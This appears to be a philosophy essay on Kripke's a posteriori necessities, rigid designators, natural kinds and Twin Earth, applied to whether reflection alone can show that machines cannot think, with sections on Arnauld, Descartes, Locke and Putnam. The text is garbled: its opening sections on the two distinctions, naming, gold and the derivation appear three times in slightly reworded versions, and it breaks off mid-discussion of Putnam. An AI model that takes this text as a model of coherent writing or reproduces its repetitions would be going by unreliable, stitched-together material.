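# A posteriori necessity, natural kinds and whether reflection alone can show that machines cannot think

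## How something can be necessary yet known only by investigation

An a posteriori necessity is a truth that could not have been otherwise but that people can learn only by investigating the world. The standard example is that water is H2O. Chemists had to discover this, and nobody could have worked it out just by thinking about the word "water". In lectures given in 1970 and published as *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke (1980) argued that nothing could have been water without being H2O. Most analytic philosophers of the time would have said that a truth could not be both necessary and knowable only by investigation.

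The idea bears on a dispute about whether machines can think. Some philosophers hold that the concepts of thought, understanding or meaning alone rule out a thinking machine, so nobody needs to examine a machine to know the answer. One reply is that these words, like "water", may name something whose nature people have to discover. If so, analysing the concept cannot show that machines lack it. Readers need a few tools from the philosophy of language to judge that reply, and these are easiest to learn on water, gold and the planet Venus, where less is at stake.

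### Two distinctions

A truth is *a priori* if someone can know it by reflection alone, and *a posteriori* if people can know it only with the help of observation. A person can still learn an a priori truth through observation. In Kripke's example, someone learns from a computer that a large number is prime. Her knowledge rests on observation because she relies on the laws of physics and on how the machine works, but someone who did the calculation could know the same thing a priori.

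A truth is *necessary* if it could not have been otherwise, and *contingent* if it could. Nine could not have failed to be odd. Richard Nixon won the American election of 1968, but he might have lost. Philosophers often put this in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that reality might have been: a necessary truth holds in all of them, while a contingent one holds in ours and fails in some other. (Kripke warned against picturing these worlds as distant countries that one inspects through a telescope. To talk about a world where Nixon lost is just to suppose that Nixon, this man, lost.)

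The a priori/a posteriori distinction concerns how we know something, while the necessary/contingent distinction concerns how things could have been, whether or not anyone knows it. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers treated the two distinctions as one. Scott Soames (2006), in *The Philosophical Significance of The Kripkean Necessary Aposteriori*, describes an orthodoxy on which a priori and necessary truth were the same thing and both came from the meanings of words. On this view, scientists find empirical truths and philosophers analyse meanings, so it is reasonable to expect that an analysis of "thought" will settle what could think.

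Kripke suggested two reasons why the distinctions had seemed to coincide. If a statement is true in every possible world, it seems that a person could run through the worlds in her head and see that it is true. And if she can know something without looking at the world, it seems that it cannot depend on what this particular world is like. Kripke thought neither inference was safe, and his counterexample to the first was Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. When he lectured, nobody had proved or refuted it. If it is true, it is presumably necessarily true, and if it is false, it is necessarily false, because arithmetic could not have come out differently. But it doesn't follow that anyone knows a priori which it is, or even that anyone could.

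The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge and Modality* distinguishes knowing a proposition's "general modal status" from knowing its truth value. To know its general modal status is to know whether it is necessary (either necessarily true or necessarily false) or contingent. A person can know this without knowing whether the proposition is true, and can know that it is true without knowing whether it is necessary. The argument about water depends on this independence.

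### Naming a thing and describing it

Kripke calls a term a *rigid designator* if it designates the same object in every possible world where that object exists. "Nixon" is rigid, but "the US President in 1970" is not, even though both designate the same man. Kripke tests for rigidity by asking what might have happened. Someone other than Nixon, such as Hubert Humphrey, might have been the US President in 1970, but no one other than Nixon might have been Nixon.

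This lets him distinguish descriptions that give the meaning of a word from descriptions that only fix what the word refers to. Suppose someone stipulates that one metre is to be the length of a certain stick, S, at a certain time. If "one metre" meant "the length of S at that time", it would be a contradiction to say that S might have been longer than a metre. But S would have been longer than a metre if someone had heated it. The stipulator uses the stick to pick out a length, and "one metre" names that length even when people talk about situations in which the stick is longer or shorter. Similarly, the surface features by which people pick out a substance fix what its name refers to but do not give the name's meaning.

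## How something can be necessary yet known only by investigation

An a posteriori necessity is a truth that could not have been otherwise but that people can learn only by investigating the world. The standard example is that water is H2O. Chemists had to discover this, and nobody could have worked it out by thinking about the word "water". The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the text of three lectures from January 1970, that nothing could have been water without being H2O. Many analytic philosophers of the time would have said that a truth could not be both necessary and knowable only by investigation.

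Some philosophers hold that the concepts of thought, understanding or meaning rule out a thinking machine, so nobody needs to examine a machine to know that it cannot think. One reply is that these words may work as "water" does, naming something whose nature people have to find out by investigation. If so, analysing the concept cannot show that machines lack it. Judging that reply requires a few tools from the philosophy of language, which are easiest to learn through the examples of water, gold and the planet Venus.

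### Two distinctions

A truth is *a priori* if someone can know it by reflection alone, and *a posteriori* if people can know it only with the help of observation. People can therefore learn an a priori truth by observation too. In Kripke's example, a person learns from a computer that some number is prime. Her knowledge rests on observation, because she relies on the laws of physics and on how the machine works, but someone who did the calculation could know the same thing a priori.

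A truth is *necessary* if it could not have been otherwise, and *contingent* if it could. Nine could not have failed to be odd. Richard Nixon won the American election of 1968, but he might have lost. Philosophers often put this in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that reality might have been: a necessary truth holds in all of them, while a contingent one holds in ours and fails in some other. (Kripke warned against picturing these worlds as distant countries that one inspects through a telescope. To talk about a world where Nixon lost is just to suppose that Nixon, this man, lost.)

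Whether a truth is a priori or a posteriori depends on how it can be known, while whether it is necessary or contingent depends on how things could have been, whether or not anyone knows it. For much of the twentieth century philosophers treated these two distinctions as one. Scott Soames (2006), in *The Philosophical Significance of The Kripkean Necessary Aposteriori*, describes an orthodoxy on which a priori and necessary truth were the same thing and both came from the meanings of words. Philosophers who believed this thought that scientists find the empirical truths and philosophers analyse meanings. On that view, it is reasonable to expect an analysis of "thought" to settle what could think.

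Kripke suggested that necessary truths and a priori truths had seemed to coincide because of two inferences, neither of which he thought safe. The first is that if a statement is true in every possible world, a person could run through the worlds in her head and see that it is true. The second is that if she knows something without looking at the world, it cannot depend on how this particular world happens to be. He cited Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, against the first. Nobody had proved or refuted it when he lectured. If it is true it is presumably necessary, and if it is false it is necessarily false, because arithmetic could not have come out differently. But it doesn't follow that anyone knows a priori which it is, or even that anyone could.

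A person can know whether a proposition is necessary or contingent without knowing whether it is true, or the reverse. "Necessary" here means either necessarily true or necessarily false. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge and Modality* distinguishes the two as knowledge of a proposition's "general modal status" and knowledge of its truth value. The argument about water depends on the two being independent.

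### Naming a thing and describing it

Kripke calls a term a *rigid designator* if it designates the same object in every possible world where that object exists. "Nixon" is rigid, but "the US President in 1970" is not, though it picks out the same man. Kripke tests for rigidity by asking what might have happened. Someone else, such as Hubert Humphrey, might have been President in 1970, but no one other than Nixon might have been Nixon.

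Kripke distinguishes two uses of descriptions. A description can give the meaning of a word, or it can only fix what the word refers to. Suppose someone stipulates that one metre is the length of a certain stick, S, at a certain time. If "one metre" meant "the length of S at that time", it would be a contradiction to say that S might have been longer than a metre then. But S would have been longer than a metre if someone had heated it. The stipulator used the stick to pick out a length, and "one metre" names that length even when people talk about situations in which the stick is longer or shorter. The stipulator knows without measuring that S is one metre long at that time, yet this is a contingent fact, so there seem to be contingent a priori truths as well as necessary a posteriori ones.

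Names of planets behave in the same way. People once used "Hesperus" for a bright body in the evening sky and "Phosphorus" for one in the morning sky, and astronomers later found that both were Venus. Could Hesperus have failed to be Phosphorus? Kripke says no, and the reason is a short piece of logic about identity:

1. Everything is necessarily identical with itself: ∀x □(x = x), where □ abbreviates "it is necessary that".
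2. If x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y.
3. One thing true of x is that it is necessarily identical with x. So if y is x, that is true of y too: ∀x∀y (x = y → □(x = y)).

An identity statement between two rigid designators is necessary if it is true. An identity statement that uses descriptions can be true without being necessary. Benjamin Franklin was both the first Postmaster General of the United States and the inventor of bifocals, but the two descriptions could easily have fitted different men.

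### Gold, water and Twin Earth

A *natural kind* is a grouping whose members belong together because of how the world is, however people sort things. Gold and tigers are the usual examples. An older tradition treated the words for such kinds as short for lists of features, and Immanuel Kant said he could know that gold is a yellow metal just by examining his concept of gold.

Kripke argues that if gold's yellow colour turned out to be an optical illusion, caused by peculiar air around the mines, and gold were really blue, newspapers would announce that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Nor is looking like gold enough to make something gold, since iron pyrites shares much of gold's appearance. Similarly, explorers might find animals that look exactly like tigers but turn out on dissection to be reptiles, and nobody would conclude that some tigers are reptiles. The surface features are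 therefore a *reference-fixing description*. People use them to pick out a sample, and the word then applies to whatever is of the same kind as the sample. Kripke imagines an artificial baptism in which someone declares that gold is the substance of the items over there, "or at any rate, by almost all of them". The "almost" allows for a little pyrites in the heap. Later speakers pick up the word from earlier ones and can use it without having seen any gold. They may all use it without knowing the *essence* of the kind, which is what makes something gold.

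The best-known case of this sort is Hilary Putnam's (1973) Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid that fills the lakes and seas and falls as rain is indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures. Putnam abbreviates its long, complicated chemical formula as XYZ. The inhabitants call the liquid "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word means the same there as at home, and would correct themselves once they found out what the liquid was. On Putnam's view, XYZ is not water. Putnam (1975) uses the case in *The meaning of 'meaning'* to show that two speakers can be in the same psychological state while their word applies to different stuff.

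All of this depends on the judgment that XYZ is not water, but a reader might prefer to say that the visitors had found a second kind of water. Kripke allows that when a sample turns out to be badly mixed, speakers may decide that there are two kinds of gold or may stop using the word. Putnam later retreated from Kripke's claims about necessity and essence, and *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that without them he loses his support for the verdict on Twin Earth. That warning seems fair, because the story on its own is evidence about how people use "water", and showing what water must be takes a further argument.

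### The derivation

Kripke had set out that argument in a 1971 paper, "Identity and Necessity", using the lectern in front of him. *Conceivability and Modal Knowledge*, an essay on how people know what is possible, quotes the passage: philosophical analysis tells us that if the lectern is not made of ice, it is necessarily not made of ice; looking and touching tell us that it isn't; so it necessarily isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) applies the same steps to water. Writing P for "water is H2O":

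1. If water is H2O, then necessarily water is H2O. (P → □P)
2. Water is H2O. (P)
3. Therefore, necessarily, water is H2O. (□P)

The second premise, that water is H2O, came from chemists. The conclusion is a posteriori because this premise is. Some philosophers doubt that water is simply H2O, but the example still shows how the reasoning works.

The first premise comes from reflection. No experiment on water could show that its composition is essential to it. Kripke says that people know such conditionals "a priori, by philosophical analysis". On his account, a philosopher who knows no chemistry can work out that *if* water has a certain underlying composition, it could not have had another, but she can't work out what that composition is.

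The first premise needs more support, because the logic of identity above was about objects such as Venus, and "water" is a general word. *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011), a set of lecture notes on the book, points out that Kripke never quite explains what rigidity would be for such words. If "cat" refers to the set of cats, it is not rigid, because there could have been different cats or none. If rigidity means only that whatever is a cat in one world is a cat in every other, it does not rule out a world with a different sort of cat that is not an animal. The notes propose a repair, which supposes that "water" names the chemical kind to which the original sample belongs, and that a thing can belong to only one chemical kind. If the sample is H2O, the kind water and the kind H2O are then the same kind, and the logic of identity applies to kinds as it does to objects. The repair looks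 sound to me, but it assumes that "water" was meant to name a chemical kind.

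## How something can be necessary yet known only by investigation

An a posteriori necessity is a truth that could not have been otherwise but that people can learn only by investigating the world. The standard example is that water is H2O. Chemists had to discover this, because nobody could have worked it out just by thinking about the word "water". Yet the philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the text of lectures he gave in 1970, that nothing could have been water without being H2O. Many analytic philosophers at the time of the lectures would have said that a truth knowable only by investigation could not be necessary.

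This idea bears on a dispute about whether machines can think. Some philosophers hold that we can rule out thinking machines just by analysing the concepts of thought, understanding or meaning, without examining any machine. One reply is that the words for these concepts may work like "water" and name something whose nature people have to discover. If so, analysing the concepts cannot show that machines lack what the words name. Judging that reply takes a few tools from the philosophy of language, which are easiest to learn through the examples of water, gold and the planet Venus.

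### Two distinctions

A truth is *a priori* if someone can know it by reflection alone, and *a posteriori* if people can know it only with the help of observation. A truth can therefore be a priori even if a particular person knows it through observation. In Kripke's example, a person learns from a computer that some number is prime. Her knowledge rests on observation because she relies on the laws of physics and on how the machine works, but someone who did the calculation could know the same thing a priori.

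A truth is *necessary* if it could not have been otherwise, and *contingent* if it could. Nine could not have failed to be odd. Richard Nixon won the American election of 1968, but he might have lost. Philosophers often put this in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that reality might have been: a necessary truth holds in all of them, while a contingent one holds in ours and fails in some other. (Kripke warned against picturing these worlds as distant countries that one inspects through a telescope. To talk about a world where Nixon lost is just to suppose that Nixon, this man, lost.)

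A truth is necessary if it could not have been false, regardless of what anyone knows. Whether it is a priori is a separate question about how it can be known. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers treated the two questions as one. Soames (2006), in *The Philosophical Significance of The Kripkean Necessary Aposteriori*, describes an orthodoxy on which a priori and necessary truth were the same thing and both came from the meanings of words. On this view, scientists find the empirical truths and philosophers analyse meanings, so it is reasonable to expect that an analysis of "thought" will settle what could think.

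Kripke suggested that people confuse being necessary with being knowable a priori because of two inferences, neither of which he thought was safe. The first is that if a statement is true in every possible world, a person could run through the worlds in her head and see that it is true. The second is that if she knows something without looking at the world, it cannot depend on how this particular world happens to be. One of his examples was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody had proved or refuted when he lectured. If it is true, it is presumably necessarily true, and if it is false, it is necessarily false, because arithmetic could not have come out differently. But it doesn't follow that anyone knows a priori which it is, or even that anyone could.

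The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge and Modality* distinguishes knowing a proposition's "general modal status" from knowing its truth value. To know its general modal status is to know whether it is necessary (here meaning necessarily true or necessarily false) or contingent. To know its truth value is to know whether it is true. A person can know either one without knowing the other, and the argument about water depends on this.

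### Naming a thing and describing it

Kripke calls a term a *rigid designator* if it designates the same object in every possible world where that object exists. "Nixon" is rigid, but "the US President in 1970" is not, even though both designate the same man. Kripke tests this by asking what might have happened. Someone else, such as Hubert Humphrey, might have been President in 1970, but no one other than Nixon might have been Nixon.

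Kripke distinguishes two uses of descriptions. A description can give the meaning of a word, or it can only fix what the word refers to. Suppose someone stipulates that one metre is the length of a certain stick, S, at a certain time. If "one metre" meant "the length of S at that time", it would be a contradiction to say that S might have been longer than a metre then. But if someone had heated the stick, it would have been longer than a metre. The stipulator used the stick to pick out a length, and "one metre" names that length even when people talk about situations in which the stick is longer or shorter. The stipulator knows without measuring that S is one metre long at that time, yet this is a contingent fact. So there seem to be contingent a priori truths as well as necessary a posteriori ones.

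Names of planets behave in the same way. People once used "Hesperus" for a bright body in the evening sky and "Phosphorus" for one in the morning sky, and astronomers later found that both were Venus. Could Hesperus have failed to be Phosphorus? Kripke says no, and the reason is a short piece of logic about identity:

1. Everything is necessarily identical with itself: ∀x □(x = x), where □ abbreviates "it is necessary that".
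2. If x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y.
3. One thing true of x is that x is necessarily identical with it. So if y is x, the same is true of y: ∀x∀y (x = y → □(x = y)).

An identity statement whose two terms are both rigid designators is necessary if it is true. An identity statement that uses ordinary descriptions can be true without being necessary. For example, Benjamin Franklin was both the first Postmaster General of the United States and the inventor of bifocals, but the two descriptions could easily have fitted different men.

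### Gold, water and Twin Earth

A *natural kind* is a group whose members belong together because of how the world is, not because of how people sort things. Gold and tigers are the usual examples. An older tradition treated the words for such kinds as abbreviations for lists of features, and Immanuel Kant thought he could know that "gold is a yellow metal" just by examining his concept of gold.

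Kripke asks what would happen if gold's yellow color turned out to be an optical illusion, caused by peculiar air around the gold mines, and gold were really blue. Newspapers would announce that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Looking like gold is also not enough to make something gold, since iron pyrites looks much like it and is only fool's gold. Similarly, explorers might find animals that look exactly like tigers but turn out to be reptiles inside, and nobody would conclude that some tigers are reptiles.

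The surface features, then, serve as a *reference-fixing description*. People use them to pick out a sample, and the word applies to whatever is of the same kind as the sample. Kripke imagines a baptism, which he admits is artificial, in which someone declares that gold is the substance found in the items over there, or in almost all of them. The "almost" allows for a little pyrites among the items. Later speakers learn the word from earlier ones and can use it without having seen any gold. Perhaps none of these speakers knows the *essence* of the kind, the feature that something must have to belong to it.

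The best-known case is Hilary Putnam's (1973) Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid that fills the lakes and falls as rain is indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures, but has a long and complicated chemical formula, which he abbreviates as XYZ. The inhabitants call this liquid "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word means the same on both planets, and would correct themselves once they found out what the liquid was. On Putnam's view, XYZ is not water. In *The meaning of ‘meaning’*, Putnam (1975) used the case to argue that two speakers can be in the same psychological state while their word applies to different stuff.

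All of this depends on the judgment that XYZ is not water, but a reader might prefer to say that the visitors had found a second kind of water. Kripke himself allows that when a sample turns out not to be uniform, speakers may decide that there are two kinds of gold, or may drop the word. Putnam later drew back from Kripke's claims about necessity and essence, and *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that without them he cannot support his own verdict on Twin Earth. That warning seems fair, because the story on its own is evidence about how people use "water", and a further argument is needed to show what water must be.

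### The derivation

Kripke put that argument most simply in a 1971 paper, "Identity and Necessity", where his example is a lectern. *Conceivability and Modal Knowledge*, an essay on how people know what is possible, quotes the passage. We know by philosophical analysis that if the lectern is not made of ice, then it is necessarily not made of ice. We know by empirical investigation that it isn't. So it necessarily isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) applies the same steps to water. Writing P for "water is H2O":

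1. If water is H2O, then necessarily water is H2O. (P → □P)
2. Water is H2O. (P)
3. Therefore, necessarily, water is H2O. (□P)

Premise 2 came from chemists, and the conclusion is a posteriori because that premise is. Some philosophers doubt that water is simply H2O, but the example shows how the reasoning works even if they are right.

Premise 1 is known by reflection. An experiment that reveals what water consists of does not also reveal that water could not have consisted of something else. Kripke therefore kept a role for reflection. On his account, a philosopher who knows no chemistry can still work out that *if* water has a certain underlying composition, it could not have had another, but she can't work out what that composition is.

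Premise 1 is open to question because the logic of identity concerned objects such as Venus, and "water" is a general word. *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011), a set of lecture notes on the book, points out that Kripke never really explains what rigidity would be for such words. If "cat" refers to the set of cats, it is not rigid, because there could have been other cats or none. If rigidity means only that whatever is a cat in one world is a cat in every other, it does not rule out a world containing a cat that is not an animal. The notes offer a repair, which assumes that "water" names the chemical kind to which the original sample belongs and that a thing can belong to only one chemical kind. If the sample is H2O, then the kind water and the kind H2O are one kind, and the logic of identity applies to kinds as it does to planets. This works only if speakers were using "water" for a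 chemical kind in the first place.

Soames questions whether people need investigation to know that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If the two names carry no descriptive meaning, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" seems to mean only that Venus is itself, which anyone can know a priori. He thinks the safe examples are claims that ascribe an essential property to something, such as the claim that a particular desk was not made of metal. People can know by reflection that if the desk was not made of metal, it could not have been, but they have to look at the desk to find out whether it was. Read as a claim about what water consists of, "water is H2O" is more like the desk example than like "Hesperus is Phosphorus".

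### Why it seems that water might have been something else

Many people feel that water could have turned out not to be H2O, and a good theory should explain that feeling rather than just reject it. Kripke himself forcefully states the objection that if the world could have turned out otherwise, it could have been otherwise. He accepts that inference but denies that water could have turned out otherwise. He says the feeling comes from a different possibility, which is real. People could have had exactly the evidence we had before chemists analysed water, with a clear, drinkable liquid in their rivers, and that liquid could have been something else.

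People on Twin Earth can say "water is not H2O" and speak truly, because they use the word for XYZ. Pereira (2023), in *Bealer to Kripke, On Mental Properties*, distinguishes whether the word "water" could have designated something other than H2O, which it could, from whether the stuff itself could have been something other than H2O, which it could not. A shorter explanation of why the identity seems contingent appeals to the description that fixes the word's reference. It is contingent that H2O is the clear liquid people drink and bathe in, and this is easy to mistake for the claim that it is contingent that water is H2O.

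Soames distinguishes ways the world can coherently be conceived to be from ways it could really have been. Someone seeing Soames's desk for the first time can conceive that it is mahogany, oak or metal. When she learns that it is mahogany, she also learns that the other two were never possible for that desk, although she could conceive of them without contradiction. Soames says the guide to what is possible is "conceivability plus knowledge of actuality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about water. Someone who doesn't know what water is made of can imagine a scene without hydrogen, but why count the liquid in that scene as water rather than something that looks like water?

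The explanation depends on a difference between how a thing appears and what it is. Kripke thought there is no such difference for pain. Other philosophers have tried to represent the difference formally by giving each word two "intensions", primary and secondary.

### From concepts to machines

*Conceptual analysis* is the attempt to work out what a concept applies to by reflecting on its use and on hypothetical cases. George Bealer (1996), in *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge*, describes the usual procedure: collect intuitions about cases, criticise them, build a theory that fits those that remain, test it on new cases and repeat. In one of his examples, a man drives for miles past what look like flocks of sheep, and believes that there is a sheep in the pasture. The animals are white poodles, but by chance one real sheep is hidden among them. His belief is true and he has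 good reason for it, yet he doesn't know that there is a sheep there. Philosophers had long defined knowledge as justified true belief, and reflecting on a case like this is enough to refute that definition without any observation.

Two more terms come up when philosophers apply this method to minds. *Intentionality* is the property of being about something, as a thought can be about Paris. It has no special connection to intending. *Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by what it is made of. A functionalist about pain would say that anything is in pain if it has a state with pain's typical causes, such as pinpricks, and its typical effects on behaviour, whether or not it has neurons.

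An *armchair verdict* is a claim that machines can or cannot think, reached by reflecting on concepts or imagined cases without empirical evidence. A functionalist who relies on analysis alone might conclude that machines can think, because the concept of thought requires only the right causal organisation. The opposite verdict is that no machine could think, because the concept of thought excludes machines.

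## The argument from an unknown essence of thought

Both armchair verdicts assume that anyone who has the concept of thought can tell, from the concept alone, what could think. Water shows how such an assumption can fail, since people used the word competently long before anyone knew what water was. Someone who believes that "thought" works in the same way can argue as follows:

1. "Thought" names whatever underlying kind unites the clear cases of thinking.
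2. People can find out which kind that is only by empirical investigation.
3. Conceptual analysis yields the reference-fixing description of thought, not its essence.
4. So nobody can show by conceptual analysis that machines lack thought.

The clear cases might be people adding up a bill, planning a journey or remembering Paris. The reference-fixing description might then be "whatever goes on in people on these occasions and leads them to sensible answers and actions". A machine that gives sensible answers shares some of the surface features of thinkers, as XYZ shares those of water, but it may or may not have the essence. Putnam (1970), in *Is semantics possible*, described this pattern for lemons and acids. Someone who calls a thing an acid indicates that it probably tastes sour in water and that an "essential nature" it shares with other acids probably accounts for the taste. According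 to Premise 1, people who call something a thinker are doing the same.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Not quite. A person can be ignorant of a thing's essence and still know some things that the essence could not be. Nobody in 1700 had heard of hydrogen, but anyone could tell without an experiment that water was not a number. An opponent could therefore accept all three premises and add that whatever thought turns out to be, reflection shows that it couldn't be anything a machine has. To block this, the argument needs one more premise:

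3a. Nothing people can learn about thought by analysis, including any limits on what kind of thing it could be, rules out the possibility that a machine has the essence of thought.

The argument is valid with 3a, but 3a is so close to the conclusion that an opponent will ask why anyone should believe it. Premises 1 to 3 supply the reason. If people have yet to discover the nature of thought, it would be surprising if they already knew enough about it to rule out every possible machine.

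Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, discusses an attempt by the philosopher Paul Ziff, made in conversation, to exclude machines in this way. Ziff argued that only living things can be conscious, and that people judge whether a thing is alive by its structure. Something that grows in the garden like a flower but has gears and vacuum tubes inside is a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. He concluded that a robot is not alive, and therefore not conscious. Putnam replied that "no robot thinks" is not true by definition, because people can imagine a robot that thinks or falls in love but cannot imagine a married bachelor. This is enough to defend 3a against Ziff, but it doesn't show that a thinking robot is possible, because people can also imagine, or seem to imagine, water without hydrogen.

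Each premise has its critics. Premise 1 fails if nothing deep unites the clear cases, or if superficialism is right that having a belief depends only on readily observed facts, such as a person's dispositions. Critics of premise 2 suspect that investigators will find several candidate kinds and have to choose between them. Premise 3 faces the most varied objections. Some philosophers argue that we can at least work out by reflection what "thought" would apply to under each hypothesis about how the world is. Others hold that mental concepts are transparent, so that anyone who fully grasps them knows the nature of what they are about. Bealer argues that "think" does not depend on hidden facts in the way that "water" does. Premise 3a depends on how much people can know a priori about what sort of thing a kind could be.

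### A version that assumes less

Premise 1 is a strong claim, because defending it requires showing both that speakers use "thought" for an underlying kind and that there is a single such kind. An attempt to name a kind can fail. In a passage of "The meaning of 'meaning'" reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, Putnam imagines a person who points to a glass and explains that "water" means this liquid. She presupposes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what other people call water. If it holds gin, her definition no longer applies, and what Putnam calls "fallback" conditions apply instead. The clear cases of thinking might similarly turn out to have no common nature.

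The weak version of the argument assumes only that, for all we can show by reflection alone, "thought" may name a kind whose essence a machine could have. Let K be the claim that "thought" names a kind with a hidden essence, let M be the claim that a machine could think, and let R(p) mean that someone can show p by reflection alone.

1. Nobody can show by reflection alone that K and M are not both true: ¬R(¬(K ∧ M)).
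2. If someone could show by reflection that no machine could think, she could also show that K and M are not both true, because the second follows trivially from the first: R(¬M) → R(¬(K ∧ M)).
3. So nobody can show by reflection alone that no machine could think: ¬R(¬M).

This is much easier to defend, because the defender doesn't have to show that thought has a hidden essence, or even that it probably has one. Someone who gives the idea one chance in ten can use the argument, provided that reflection cannot reduce that chance to zero. Anyone who offers an armchair proof must rule out the combination of K and M.

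The weak version concludes only that reflection does not settle whether machines can think, so a philosopher could accept it while thinking machine thought very unlikely. "For all reflection tells us" also has to mean more than that nobody has found a proof yet. When Kripke lectured, nobody could rule out either answer to Goldbach's conjecture, but there might have been a proof to find. The defender therefore needs some reason to think that more reflection would not help, and relies on the comparison with water. Reflection can also be used to challenge that comparison. Kripke worked out how people use "gold" by asking what they would say if it turned out to be blue. A similar exercise might show that people don't use "thought" for a hidden kind at all, in which case the weak version would fail too.

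### Two possible essences

Someone who accepts premise 1 can replace water with thought in Kripke's derivation, but the result depends on what investigators find. Suppose first that thought is a certain sort of computation, C, and then that it is instead a biological process, B, which only living cells can carry out. "Machine" here means a device without living cells.

| Step | If the essence is computational | If the essence is biological | How people could know it |
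|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If thought is C, it is necessarily C | If thought is B, it is necessarily B | By reflection |
| 2 | Thought is C | Thought is B | By investigation |
| 3 | Thought is necessarily C | Thought is necessarily B | By investigation, through step 2 |
| 4 | Some machine could carry out C, so a machine could think | No machine could carry out B, so no machine could think | By investigation, through steps 2 and 3 |

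In the biological case, machine thought is impossible in the same way that water without hydrogen is impossible, and better engineering would not change that. But nobody could know this by reflection alone, because step 2 would be a discovery about brains. A philosopher who concluded from the concept of thought alone that no machine could think would believe a necessary truth without knowing that it was true.

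The same reasoning blocks attempts to prove by reflection alone that machines *could* think. One attempt relies on the fact that people can coherently describe a thinking robot. But if thought is B, they have imagined a robot that acts as thinkers act and have misdescribed it, like someone who imagines a lake of XYZ and calls it water. Another attempt relies on a functional analysis of the concept of thought, but premise 3 applies to that analysis as much as to any other. In the weak version, one only has to replace M with ¬M. If reflection cannot exclude a hidden essence that machines lack, it cannot show that a machine could think. Even the claim that machine thought is "at least possible" goes too far if it means more than "possible for all we know".

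Step 2 in the computational column is also harder to establish than it may look. *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) notes that philosophers usually introduce computationalism as an empirical hypothesis, open to disconfirmation, and that computation could explain behaviour even if mental states involve something more. Piccinini (2004), in *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, distinguishes the claim that the relations among mental states are computational from the claim that those relations make the states what they are. Psychologists could find excellent evidence for the first claim without showing that computation is the essence of thought. The case against machines can also mix empirical and conceptual claims. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, John Searle's argument against thinking computers rests on the claims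 that brains cause minds, which sounds empirical, and that syntax does not suffice for semantics, which sounds conceptual.

### Arnauld's triangle

Long before Kripke, people suspected that a clear concept can leave out part of a thing's nature. René Descartes argued that he could think clearly and distinctly of himself as a thinking thing that takes up no space, and of body as something that takes up space and doesn't think. He held that God could create separately whatever a person can clearly and distinctly think of separately, and concluded that mind and body are two things.

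In 1641 the theologian Antoine Arnauld answered Descartes with an example from geometry, which appears in Descartes's *Objections III and IV, and Replies*. A triangle drawn in a semicircle, with the diameter as one side, has a right angle. A person may know this for certain and still doubt Pythagoras's theorem, that the square on the longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two. He may even deny it if some fallacy has misled him. If he reasons as Descartes does, he will wrongly conclude that the theorem is no part of the triangle's essence and that God could make a right-angled triangle for which it is false. Arnauld suggested that someone who knows himself only as a thinking thing may be making the same mistake, and that taking up space may also belong to his nature.

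Descartes replied that the cases differ in three ways. First, mind and body are complete things, able to exist on their own, while the equality between the squares is only a property. Second, nobody can clearly understand a triangle as having that property without seeing that it has a right angle, whereas people can understand mind without body and body without mind. Third, someone can think of the triangle without thinking of the equality, but can't clearly understand the triangle as lacking it. The same person can understand the mind while denying that it has any bodily attribute.

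The last of these is the most interesting for the question about machines, since it implies that a hidden connection between mind and body would show up when someone tried to deny it. This does not hold in general, because a person in 1700 could have denied that water contained hydrogen without any sense of incoherence. Descartes would have to say that the concept of mind, unlike the concept of water, is good enough for such a denial to expose the connection. But he conceded that nobody can know that she has "adequate" knowledge of a thing, meaning knowledge of all its properties, unless God tells her so. He claimed to need only a "complete" understanding, enough to recognise mind as a thing in its own right. Philosophers still discuss which of the two his proof requires, most recently in *Conceivability, possibility and essence* (2025).

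Arnauld's example supports premise 3 better than premise 2. It shows that someone can grasp a thing clearly and miss part of its essence. But the man who doubts Pythagoras's theorem can correct his error by doing more geometry, without making any observations, because the theorem is a priori, unlike the composition of water.

### Locke on thinking matter

John Locke came closer to the conclusion about machines when he wrote in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that we "possibly shall never be able to know, whether any material being thinks, or no". He thought we cannot learn by contemplating our own ideas whether God has given some suitably arranged system of matter the power to think, or has joined an immaterial thinking thing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some issues in Locke's Philosophy of Mind* explains that he treated the two hypotheses equally because we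 cannot understand how motion in a body could produce pleasure or pain, whether in that body or in an immaterial soul.

Many of Locke's contemporaries found this alarming. Among those who answered him, Samuel Clarke, a theologian in Isaac Newton's circle, tried in 1707 and 1708 to show from our ideas alone that thinking matter involves a contradiction. Locke thought nobody could settle the question that way.

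Locke did not hold premises 1 and 2. He suspected that people might never learn the answer, whereas premise 2 leaves it to investigation. He also thought that God might "superadd" thought to matter, as he adds life to a peach tree, without changing the essence of matter. Thought would then be an added power and, unlike water, need not have a hidden material nature. Although Locke left the main question open, he thought he knew a priori one limit on how matter could come to think, which was that it could never produce thought by itself. He used this claim in arguing that God is immaterial. When critics accused him of contradicting himself, he answered that God could, without contradiction, give matter a power that it could not have given itself.

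### Putnam's robots

Hilary Putnam used water as an example in discussing machines a decade before Kripke's lectures. In *Minds and machines* (1960), he set out to show that the puzzles about mind and body are "wholly linguistic and logical in character". He thought they would arise for any computing system that can answer questions about its own structure.

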